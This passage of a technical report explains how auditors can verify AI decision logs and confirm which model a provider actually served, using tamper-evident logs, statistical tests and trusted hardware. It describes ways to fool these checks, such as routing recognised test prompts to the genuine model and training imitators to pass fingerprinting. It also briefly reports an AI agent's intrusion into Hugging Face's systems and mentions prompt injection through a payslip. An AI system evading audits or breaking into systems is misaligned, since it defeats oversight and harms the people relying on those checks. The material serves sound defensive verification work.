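Sequence numbers reveal a discarded refusal if the bank assigns them when applications arrive, before the model scores them, because the missing record leaves a gap. If the bank numbers only the decisions it keeps, the log runs from 1 to 99,700 without a gap. In the loan case, the bank should therefore issue a numbered receipt when an application arrives and a second receipt with the decision.

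Few people will ever check a receipt, but the bank cannot know who will. Suppose each applicant independently has a 1% chance of checking. If the bank omits 300 applicants' entries, the chance that none of them checks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so there is a 95% chance that at least one omission will be discovered. A single omission is much less likely to be detected, unless the person concerned is already contesting the decision.

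An auditor can also reconcile the log with a count that the bank does not control. Suppose the bank buys a report from a credit bureau for every application. If the bureau's invoices cover 100,000 reports and the log has 99,700 entries, the bank has 300 cases to explain. Some may be applicants who withdrew. The auditor should match individual files as well as totals, since 300 duplicate entries would hide 300 missing ones. Once reconciled, the log gives the auditor a full list to sample from.

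Investigators had to work without such a count after an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an analysis of the "full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July. The version quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) is worded more cautiously and covers about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover", from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face took these from the agent's logs in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and matched them with its own logs.

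According to Kuan's summary of that account, Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. Investigators cannot tell from the recovered entries how many others there were. If the sandboxes had regularly sent an entry count and the latest hash to a witness, investigators could have worked out how many entries were missing, but not what they contained.

### Answering before the record is on disk

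Evidence can also disappear without anyone cheating. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the new data in memory for a while before writing it to disk. If the bank's server sends a refusal and then loses power during that interval, the applicant has a letter that the log doesn't record. Beshane's central point is that a system cannot guarantee that the evidence will survive a crash if it answers before the log entry is safely on disk.

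RuntimeGuard-AI V2 lets the operator choose when it answers. Beshane measured each option on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four parallel workers and 2,048-byte prompts.

| What happens before the answer | Requests a second | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| The system applies its rule and records nothing | 1,717,597 | 0.001 milliseconds |
| It writes and signs a record that may still be in memory | 27,193 | 0.14 milliseconds |
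| It forces the record's data to disk | 240 | 16.0 milliseconds |
| It forces the data and the file's details to disk | 244 | 16.0 milliseconds |

Waiting for the disk makes the system more than a hundred times slower. Extra workers do not help, because the system writes one record at a time to keep the records in order. The median delay rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to about 32 with eight.

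At 240 records a second, the bank could write a year's decisions to disk in seven minutes, so it has no good reason to answer before saving the record. A provider that serves thousands of requests a second cannot make a separate disk write for each one. It could save records in batches and hold back each answer until its batch is on disk, or it could answer at once and issue receipts marked as not yet durable. Beshane did not measure this kind of batching.

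The prototype also protects the log's numbering when failures occur. If a write fails, it stops instead of skipping to the next number, since a gap would later look like a deletion. If a client repeats a request because the first answer was lost, it returns the original decision without adding a second entry. After a restart, it discards any half-written final record, refuses to open a log with gaps, and recovers 100,000 records in just under a second.

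These results come from one author, one computer and one simple rule that looks for patterns in text. Beshane discloses that the released code did not reproduce the performance claims of an earlier published version, and rebuilt the system for that reason. The restart check would also accept an older copy of the whole log, so the bank still needs a witness. The prototype records whatever model name the caller supplies, without checking that this model ran.

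### Personal data in an append-only log

Payslips are poorly suited to a log that nobody can alter, so the bank can log their hashes instead. *Mandato* describes this as a way to hold less personal data, as the GDPR requires. But Beshane warns that hashing does not make a field confidential if the field has few possible values.

A reader of the log could find the applicant's debt share by hashing every whole percentage, just as a competitor could find an unprotected cut-off. A date of birth within the last century has about 36,500 possible values. A nine-digit identity number has a billion, but a computer can try them all in 17 minutes at a million hashes a second. A whole record is harder to guess from its hash, but a former partner who knows every field except the score could find the score the same way. Inclusion proofs create a similar risk because they can reveal the hash of a stranger's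 file, such as L4 in the example.

To stop readers from guessing a hashed value, the bank can join a salt, a long random number, to the value before hashing it, as it did with its 12% cut-off. *MemMark* (2026), a method for tracing changes in an AI agent's stored memory, includes a salt in the commitment for each decision. The bank should use a new salt for every field and keep the salts outside the log, since a reader who has a field's salt can try guessing its value again. Separate salts also let the bank reveal the applicant's score to an expert while keeping her address hidden.

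Salting also helps with deletion. If the bank has to erase an old file because it no longer has a legal reason to keep it, it can delete the documents and the salts and leave the salted hashes in the log. The chain and the tree still verify because they depend only on the hashes, and without the salts nobody can recover the data by guessing. In *MemMark*, each record also carries its own inclusion proof, so a verifier can check a surviving record even if others are missing.

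The bank could abuse this by erasing embarrassing files and citing data protection. It should therefore log each deletion as a new event, with the reason and the name of whoever approved it, and suspend deletion while a case is in dispute. An auditor can then check whether the bank erases contested refusals more often than other files. Whether a regulator would accept a leftover salted hash as full erasure is a legal question.

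### Trusting the operator's records in the Horizon case

An organisation can cause serious harm when it treats its own records as beyond doubt, as the British Post Office did with Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and the Post Office installed in branches from late 1999. Between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, the Post Office prosecuted postmasters and other staff in England and Wales, using Horizon's data as evidence that money was missing (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025).

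Some people outside the branches could change those data. A draft summary from the litigation, which the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published as evidence, not as a finding, describes "Privileged Users" of the database that generated the branch accounts. Branch staff could see an amended transaction in their own log, but it looked like any other transaction from the branch. No record listed everyone who had held privileged access. The draft states that no evidence had been seen of Post Office employees ever having it.

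A hash chain alone would not have exposed such a change. If a privileged user had added a transaction through the normal software, it would have entered the chain as a valid entry from the branch. A signature made in the branch would have helped if only the postmaster held the key, because the added transaction would have lacked the signature. The bank in the loan case can likewise give each reviewer and administrator a separate key and log every use of privileged access.

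Database integrity means something different from log integrity, and the two are easily confused. In the High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, Fraser (2019) quotes the expert witness Dr Worden on the rules that a database enforces, such as the rule that no invoice can exist without a matching customer. A privileged user can make a false change that obeys all of these rules.

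Worden also explained why accountants check their books against the physical cash and stock. Counting these is expensive, so businesses did it rarely and then struggled to trace old mistakes. Double-entry bookkeeping records each transaction in two places, so an error in one column immediately unbalances the books. But if a faulty program makes matching errors in both, the books still balance and only a cash count will reveal the problem.

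Even then, the count shows only that the cash and the books disagree. The Post Office used Horizon's data to hold postmasters liable for the difference. According to RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, the Inquiry found that senior people knew the version in use until 2010 could make errors, and that bosses who should have known it was faulty "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The Inquiry's chairman began with a working assumption that the current version was more robust, but wrote in 2025 that this assumption may no longer be justified, given evidence from Fujitsu and postmasters.

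An auditor who finds 300 more credit reports than log entries should not assume that either the bureau or the bank is right. Even a perfectly kept Horizon log would have contained any shortfall created by a bug. To find that kind of error, somebody has to redo the calculation.

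## Re-running a model to check that it produced the recorded output

The expert in file 48,213 has already redone the bank's credit model calculation, which is simple to do. In principle he could check the refusal letter the same way, by sending the recorded prompt to the named language model and comparing its output with the letter. If the texts differ, the provider may have substituted another model.

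But honest re-runs of a language model often differ too, and random sampling is only part of the reason. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At temperature 0 it always picks the token with the highest score (greedy decoding), so chance should play no part. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers when it was sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

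### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Starting with 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. Starting with 4 + 4 gives 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model adds an enormous number of terms for each token. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and all later tokens depend on that choice.

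The output varies because a server processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up long sums. The bank's request might share a batch with two others at three in the morning and with 200 at noon, and the sums would then round differently. Many engineers instead blame the parallel design of graphics processors (GPUs), on the theory that the order of additions depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab found that this is not the cause. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time, and a language model normally generates text without any operation whose order depends on which part finishes first.

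The remedy is to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When an operation covers 1,000 earlier tokens, for example, a batch-invariant kernel can always split the work into three blocks of 256 and one of 232. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The server was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers with a smaller Qwen3 model, though the lab had put little effort into speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, builds on these kernels.

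If the provider and the verifier both use batch-invariant kernels on the same hardware and software, the verifier can require an exact match. On a different GPU or software version, the results may still differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, under greedy decoding, one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and its response length by 9,000 tokens, depending on the number and type of GPUs and the batch size. A court-appointed expert is unlikely to have the same machines as the provider, so he needs a test that tolerates small differences.

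### Scoring near-misses with Token-DiFR

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, propose such a test, called Token-DiFR. The verifier doesn't write a second letter and compare the two. He takes the provider's letter and asks, at each position, which token his own copy of the model would have picked next, given the provider's text up to that point. An early difference therefore can't throw off the rest of the comparison. He can also process all the positions at once, which often gives three to five times the throughput of writing the text. The test goes as follows:

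1. The bank and the provider agree on the weights, the numerical precision, the temperature and any filters that exclude unlikely tokens. The bank sends a random seed with each request.
2. At each position, the provider's model computes a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token. The software uses the seed to draw a random number for each token from a bell-like distribution named after Gumbel, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the logit. It picks the token with the highest total. Over many seeds, this gives the same results as drawing from the model's weighted list.
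3. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished letter through a trusted copy of the model. He generates the same random numbers from the seed and finds the token with the highest total.
4. If his token matches the provider's, the score is 0. Otherwise the score is the difference between the two totals, up to a fixed maximum. A token that his filters would have excluded gets the maximum.
5. He averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold, which he has set beforehand by scoring text from set-ups he knows to be honest.

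Suppose the letter begins "Your existing debts", the temperature is 1, and the verifier's copy gives these invented values for the third word:

| Candidate | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| debts | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| loans | 4.6 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| commitments | 3.9 | −0.3 | 3.6 |

The verifier's copy would have picked "loans", so "debts" gets a score of 5.3 − 5.2 = 0.1. Rounding could explain that. If the provider's GPU computed logits of 5.06 for "debts" and 4.55 for "loans", the totals were 5.26 and 5.25, so the provider's copy picked "debts". If the letter had said "commitments", the score would have been 1.7, which rounding is unlikely to explain. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, honestly on matching hardware, about 99.9% of tokens scored 0.12 or less. When they quantised its weights to 4 bits, more than 1% of tokens scored above 1.

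One matching token proves little, because even a wrong set-up usually picks the right token. Honest providers and verifiers generally agreed on over 98% of tokens, although one honest set-up managed only 95%. The 4-bit models still matched on 92% to 93%.

Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a random batch of text from the altered model scores higher than a random batch from an honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For 4-bit quantisation, the AUC exceeded 0.999 with 300 tokens, roughly the length of a letter. When they counted only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches, the AUC for their most difficult model fell to 0.977, and it took 1,000 tokens to reach 1. The stricter figure matters to the bank because testing 10,000 letters one by one with a 1%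 false-alarm rate would lead it to accuse an honest provider 100 times.

Smaller changes take more text to detect. Compressing only the model's working memory of earlier tokens to 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On the most difficult model, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1 when the hardware matched. When the honest runs came from different types of GPU, the increase went undetected even with 10,000 tokens. With batches that large, the test can show that the provider used the wrong set-up somewhere in a group of letters, but it can't identify which letters were affected.

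A provider that chose the seed could generate several letters with different seeds and keep whichever it liked. If the bank chooses the seed instead, nearly every token is fixed. Without a seed, the verifier can only check whether the text is about as surprising, on average, as the named model's text should be. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that check by adjusting the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average surprise matched, but Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model.

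At temperature 0, generation uses no random numbers, so anyone with the weights can spot-check a provider without a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit model and SiliconFlow's to those of an 8-bit one, consistent with what each advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably accounts for much of the difference. A high divergence score therefore shows that something in the set-up differs, but the verifier still has to find out what. A dishonest provider could also pass this check by serving the right model only for requests at temperature 0.

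The test requires the model's weights and the details of the provider's sampling software. Karvonen and colleagues did not try it on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model by letting a small one propose tokens. The test also does not check whether the text is true. The letter in file 48,213 would pass if the named model wrote that the applicant's debts were the reason for the refusal, even if that was not the real reason.

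### What matching activations prove

Comparing tokens is a coarse check because two different models often pick the same one. Other methods compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally to produce each token. The provider saves a compressed sample of the activations with the text, and the verifier runs the text through their own copy of the model and compares its activations with the sample. TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, records the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer and their positions. In Activation-DiFR, the provider and the verifier use a shared random matrix to compress thousands of activations into a few numbers, and the verifier measures the distance between the two results.

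Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. It needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. In Karvonen and colleagues' hardest case, where the provider and verifier used different GPUs, it needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32. Neither method requires a shared sampling seed, but both require the provider to change its software to save the activations.

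Matching activations show only that somebody ran the text through the right model. Suppose a small model, or a clerk, writes the applicant's letter. The provider then feeds the letter to the large model, saves the activations and sends both to the bank. The verifier feeds the same letter to his own copy of the large model and gets the same activations, because they depend on the text and the model, not on who wrote the text. Token-DiFR would probably catch this, since a letter from another source would rarely contain the tokens that the large model would generate with the given seed.

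A provider might save money by generating text with a small model and only reading it with the large one. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a cheating provider would gain little, because it would have to run the large model anyway. But they also say that reading a finished text is often several times more efficient than generating one.

### Testing text without a seed

Most customers cannot set a seed that the verifier can reproduce, and many see only the output text. They can still collect many answers and test statistically whether the named model is likely to have produced them.

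Gao, Liang and Guestrin's Model Equality Testing compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the provider and one from a trusted copy of the model. It measures string similarity within each set and between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be as similar as answers from the same set. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights. These results don't establish fraud, because some of the 11 may have quantised the model and others may have changed a template, as Cerebras and DeepInfra did.

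For each prompt, a rank test by Zhu and colleagues takes one answer from the provider and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. It orders all the answers by their probability under the local model and records the position of the provider's answer. If the provider is honest, every position should be equally common over many prompts. The test could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from unquantised ones.

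Both tests work poorly when a provider substitutes another model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this case and also allows for honest providers that change the temperature, add a system prompt or penalise repeated words without telling anyone. The developer of one of the tested models seems to apply a repetition penalty on its own service, so a test that allowed only the standard settings could wrongly flag the developer.

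The method assumes that honest changes affect the whole batch, while substitution affects individual answers. Suppose the bank sends 200 requests and the provider answers 20 of them with another model. An auditor with the named model's weights calculates how surprising each answer is compared with what that model would typically write. He then finds the single temperature that brings the batch closest to normal. If the provider had only raised the temperature, nearly all the answers would look ordinary after this adjustment. With substitution, some of the 20 still stand out, and he counts the answers more than three standard deviations above the expected level. He sets the threshold by running the same procedure on local answers produced under 16 to 19 legitimate settings and using the most tolerant result.

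An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 US cents and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. Across 26 services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of answers were substituted, the method flagged the service at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. The adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank test never reached that rate in the cases where *API-TAIL* compared them at this budget. However, the developers of the newer method ran that comparison, and partial substitution is harder to detect than the whole-service differences that Gao and colleagues measured.

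The failures involved substitutes closely related to the models they replaced. When the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform with default settings, the method never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. A provider that keeps its old versions running could easily make this substitution.

### Asking for a random number

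If the verifier doesn't have the model's weights, he can compare the provider's answers with those of a service he trusts. The cheapest way is to ask both repeatedly for a random choice, such as a number between 1 and 100. Language models pick some numbers more often than others, and which numbers these are differs between models.

Bruckner asked 165 models for numbers, letters, words, colours, animals, cities and coin flips in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. That gave 40 combinations of question and language, usually with 30 answers each. In the median combination, the model gave its most common answer 71% of the time. The survey took about 326,000 requests and cost 34 dollars, or 21 cents a model. To check a service, the verifier compares how often that service and the trusted one give each answer.

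A threshold that rejects fewer honest services also accepts more impostors. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, both were 7.3% with all 40 combinations and 10.6% with eight combinations (about 120 one-word queries). A flag is therefore weak evidence of cheating if few providers cheat. If five of 100 services cheat, a test with 7.3% error rates would flag about seven of the 95 honest services and four or five of the cheats.

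The method needs an immediate answer, so it excludes models that must reason first. It also picks up legitimate differences in how companies serve a model. Of 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, 10 differed by more than Bruckner would expect from a genuine match.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a method that also asks for random digits or strings. A classifier uses 179 features of each string, such as how often symbols repeat and whether the string has the requested format, to estimate which known model wrote it. The auditor runs a trial on known models to determine how many queries the audit needs for a chosen error rate, and fixes that number before contacting the suspect service. The number is roughly inversely proportional to the share of substituted answers, so detecting 5% substitution takes about twice as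 many queries as detecting 10%.

IRIS detected 30% substitution 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, but these figures cover only pairs of models whose strings differed enough to qualify. When the substitute was known, IRIS estimated the substituted share to within four percentage points. In a live test, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same named model. Zhang and colleagues attribute these flags to real differences in quantisation and kernels. A customer who cares only about outright substitution would find many of them unhelpful.

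*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports two measures rather than a single verdict. The first is an average deviation, found by sending the same prompt many times, counting the answers and comparing the counts with the probabilities that a trusted service reports. The second is how far the worst runs deviate in a separate set of long texts, which in the paper's tests was 20 runs of 500 tokens for each service. A service that occasionally sends requests to a badly degraded copy of the model could have a good average and a few very bad runs.

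In a test of seven services that offered DeepSeek models, neither score was closely related to accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But on Terminal-Bench, where a model carries out long tasks on a computer, large deviations in a service's worst runs coincided with a success rate that fell as tasks exposed the model to more of the service's output. Seven services are too few to establish the cause. If the pattern holds, an occasional bad run poses less risk to a bank that uses a model to extract a single figure than to one that uses it to handle a whole application.

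### Passing the test with the wrong model

A provider that recognises test questions can send them to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one. If the questions are public, the provider can recognise them with a simple lookup. Keeping them secret helps only until the provider has seen them. Wu and colleagues point out that adding a fresh random code to each question stops the provider from preparing answers but not from noticing that it is a test.

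Bruckner suggests rewording everyday questions for each audit, and argues that a provider able to imitate a model's answers to any such question would in effect have to run that model. But an auditor asks a limited range of questions, so a weaker model only has to imitate the answers to those. In GhostPrint, a 2026 study that both Zhang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues cite, another team fine-tuned a weaker model to do this and fooled fingerprinting audits, although the model did not become equal to the one it imitated. Passing a test based on random numbers is therefore good evidence that a careless provider ran the model it claimed to, but poor evidence if the provider expects the test.

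The bank can make imitation much harder by testing its ordinary work. With Token-DiFR, it can store the prompt, seed and text of every letter, and choose months later which letters to check. The provider cannot treat those requests differently, because the bank has not yet chosen them when the provider answers. *API-TAIL* also scores answers to ordinary prompts, so the bank could use its letters for that test too, as long as it calibrates the test on similar letters.

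### Choosing a check by access

| What the verifier has | Suitable check | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights and the seed | Exact comparison if hardware and batch-invariant kernels match; otherwise Token-DiFR on stored text | Small changes hidden by differences between GPUs |
| The weights but no seed | *API-TAIL* on ordinary requests, with spot checks at temperature 0 | A close relative of the named model; a provider that behaves well only at temperature 0 |
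| Text only, plus a trusted service for comparison | IRIS or Bruckner's one-word questions as a first screen, and Wu and colleagues' two scores for long tasks | A provider that recognises the questions or has trained a model to imitate the answers |

The bank in the loan case has only the text, because the provider doesn't share the model's weights. The bank could move to a higher row of the table by specifying an open-weight model in the contract and requiring the provider to accept seeds and disclose its sampling method. Or the provider could give the weights to an independent auditor in confidence.

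Text-only checks help least when the bank buys directly from the company that developed the model. The bank can expose a reseller by comparing its answers with those from the developer's own service, but nobody else runs a trusted copy that the bank could use to check the developer. The bank can detect a change by comparing this month's answers with last month's, but this won't reveal that the developer has served a smaller model from the start. To detect that, the bank would need evidence from inside the provider's machines, such as a hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof of the computation.

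## Using trusted hardware to attest what was run

Some processors can produce this kind of evidence. They set aside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter, and sign a statement, called an attestation, about the software loaded there. On servers, the TEE is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

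A large language model also needs a GPU, and NVIDIA has offered a protected mode for its GPUs since the H100 generation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that this mode requires a protected virtual machine on the main processor.

### Attesting one letter

Suppose the provider had drafted the letter in file 48,213 on a server with an Intel processor and an H100. These steps combine the protocol in PAL\*M, the system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, with the GPU checks that Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe:

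1. The provider's server selects an image, which is a file that contains the virtual machine's operating system and the program that runs the language model. The processor hashes the image before starting it, and this hash is called the measurement.
2. The virtual machine sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a report with that number and measurements of its firmware, signed with an attestation key. NVIDIA burns another key into each chip during manufacture, and that key vouches for the attestation key. The processor and the GPU encrypt the data that pass between them.
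3. The bank sends its prompt with a random number of its own. The program hashes the model's weights and the prompt, writes the letter and hashes that too.
4. The processor puts these hashes, the bank's number, the GPU's report and the measurement from step 1 into one report. A small protected program from Intel signs it, and the signed report is called a quote.
5. The verifier checks that the signatures lead back to Intel's and NVIDIA's keys and that NVIDIA has not revoked its certificates. He looks for the bank's random number, which shows that the provider hasn't reused an old quote. He then compares every measurement with a list of approved values, and the letter with its hash.

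If the provider had loaded a smaller model, the hash of the weights would differ from the one it had committed to. If the provider had rewritten the program to report a false hash, the measurement of the image would differ.

The provider can use one quote for many letters. When the program starts, it can create a signing key inside the protected area and include the public half in its quote. It then signs each letter with the secret half, so the verifier checks the quote once and an ordinary signature for each letter. *ENCLAVEX* uses a separate attestation service, which runs in its own TEE and issues a signing key only after checking both the virtual machine and the GPU.

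The bank could attest the 14% score in the same way but without the GPU, because its trees run on an ordinary processor.

### Whom the verifier still has to trust

The verifier has to trust Intel and NVIDIA to have built the hardware correctly and kept their keys secret. Outsiders can check little of this. Most of NVIDIA's system is closed, so Gu and colleagues worked out what its parts do by intercepting messages and reading patents. They could not tell for certain which of two security processors on the chip produces the attestation, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and the other in its patents.

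Someone the verifier trusts must also read the source code and confirm that it produces the image before approving that image, because a matching hash doesn't show what the program does. If the provider alone writes the list of approved values, the verifier is still relying on the provider's word.

Administrators are another risk. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine and act there with full rights without changing the launch measurement. *ENCLAVEX* therefore gives keys only to the attested application and disables the functions that copy its memory to a file.

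The bank may not be connected to the machine it has checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could show the customer a valid attestation from one server and divert the connection to a compromised one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The main danger for the bank is that someone else reads the payslips. If the quote contains the letter's hash, a letter from the compromised server fails the check unless that server can forge quotes.

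Attestation doesn't show that the input is true either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that a trusted computer can certify that data came from a particular source, but not that the source was right. A false income or a wrong reason in the letter would therefore still get a valid quote.

### Tracing what the program did after loading

The processor measures the image before the program has read any input. If the program has a memory bug, a specially made payslip could make it run its own instructions in an order its developers never intended. The quote would still verify because the image wouldn't have changed. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that redirects a GPU program in this way by overwriting a return address, which tells the program where to continue when a function ends.

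WarpGuard, developed mainly at NVIDIA, records the path a program takes and compares it with a map of permitted paths, which a trusted system prepares beforehand from a clean copy of the program. It follows both the CPU and the GPU, because an attacker can also interfere where one passes work to the other. For example, the CPU might launch a genuine GPU program at the wrong moment, and neither processor's own path would look unusual. WarpGuard therefore also records which GPU program each point in the main program launched, and with what settings.

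GPUs run thousands of threads at once, in groups of 32 called warps. The threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction together, so WarpGuard writes one record per warp instead of one per thread.

Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced Guo's attack, which makes a program jump from a function that adds 1 into one that adds 10. WarpGuard detected it because the map contained no path from the end of the first function to the second. The researchers did not test attacks on the handover between processors. The prototype lists the launches for a person to check and collects the main processor's records without checking them.

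Lindenmeier and colleagues ran eight image-processing models on a small computer designed for robots. The models ran 15.5 to 120 times slower when WarpGuard recorded every block of instructions, and 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when it recorded only the start of each function. They call the overhead moderate, and most of it comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. If these figures carried over to language models, even the lowest would nearly double the computing time for each of the bank's letters.

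WarpGuard also depends on the operating system and GPU drivers being trustworthy, and the provider controls both. So it can help the provider detect an outside attacker, but the bank can't use it alone to check the provider. Running it inside an attested virtual machine might solve this, because the measurement would then cover the operating system.

Path tracing would not detect a payslip that contains hidden instructions for the language model. The instructions reach the model as ordinary text, so the program still takes a permitted path even though it outputs the wrong income figure.

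### Attesting data, training and tests

A quote can also certify how a model or dataset was produced, which researchers call property attestation. PAL\*M produces quotes for preparing a dataset, computing statistics on it, training, fine-tuning, quantising and testing a model, and answering prompts. Each quote contains hashes of the inputs and outputs, so a verifier can link them.

In the loan case, one quote could attest that the loan data with hash A contain no nationality field, and another that training on the data with hash A produced the model with hash C. The verifier would then know, without seeing any of the loans, that the model never received that field. He would still have to consider whether another field, such as the postcode, reveals much the same information.

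PAL\*M can also link a quantised model to its original weights, which an ordinary signature cannot do. The verifier doesn't need to reproduce the quantised file, because the quote contains the hashes of both the original and the quantised model.

Large datasets usually stay on an ordinary disk outside the protected area, so if PAL\*M hashed the dataset only once at the start, the machine's owner could replace records afterwards. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record, together with its position, when the program reads it. Because training reads the records in random order, PAL\*M combines the hashes by multiplying them and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number.

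Suppose three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7 and the prime is 101. The product of the hashes is 105, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 101, regardless of the order in which the records are read. If someone replaces the second record with one whose hash is 6, the product becomes 126 and the remainder 25. Swapping two records on the disk also changes the remainder, because each hash includes the record's position.

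Chantasantitam and colleagues measured the overhead on an Intel server with an H100. The table shows their results for data kept on disk, with the extra time calculated from their timings. "Llama" refers to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing statistics on a large collection of books | 332 minutes | 577 minutes | 74% |
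| Training GPT-2, a small language model | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1% |
| Testing Llama on multiple-choice questions | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |
| Answering a single prompt with Llama | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |
| Answering 50 prompts in one session with Llama | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |

The PAL\*M paper's own percentages are lower because it divides the extra time by the total time with PAL\*M. It puts the overhead of common operations below 11%, although by that measure the multiple-choice test reached 11.2% and the session 11.4%.

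Hashing a dataset takes almost no time if the dataset fits in protected memory. The single prompt is slow mainly because PAL\*M spends about 27 seconds hashing, mostly on the model's 15 gigabytes of weights. A provider that hashed the weights once and kept them in protected memory could avoid most of this delay for later prompts.

### What the protection itself costs

Those timings don't include the overhead of the TEE, since the tests without PAL\*M also ran inside one. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured that overhead on a server with eight B200 GPUs by running the same work with the protection on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor that benefits from low figures, but they also report the poor results.

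Running language models on trusted hardware reduced throughput by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, and by 34% to 39% with an unmodified version of SGLang on one GPU. Calculations ran at about the same speed, but moving commands and data between chips took longer. Each command to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. The unmodified software also made the GPU wait after every token. Training on eight GPUs typically took 10% to 13% longer because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

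When a model runs on several GPUs, the loss is largest for short answers. On eight GPUs, it was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and 1% for answers of 2,048. The bank's letters are about 300 tokens long, so their loss would be close to the higher figure. On a single GPU with modified software, the loss stayed below 1% even for 256-token answers.

Schambach and colleagues found a much larger throughput overhead of 35% to 63% on an H200, an older GPU. Software settings may explain part of the difference, but the models and hardware also differed. A bank should therefore ask for measurements on the provider's actual set-up. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes, and they assumed that the protection works.

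### Attacks published since 2025

Several research teams have since broken that protection. Two of the attacks need only control of a server's software or firmware. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes StackWarp, which diverts a program running in a protected virtual machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack in which malicious motherboard firmware prevents the processor from setting up its memory protection properly, while the processor still reports success.

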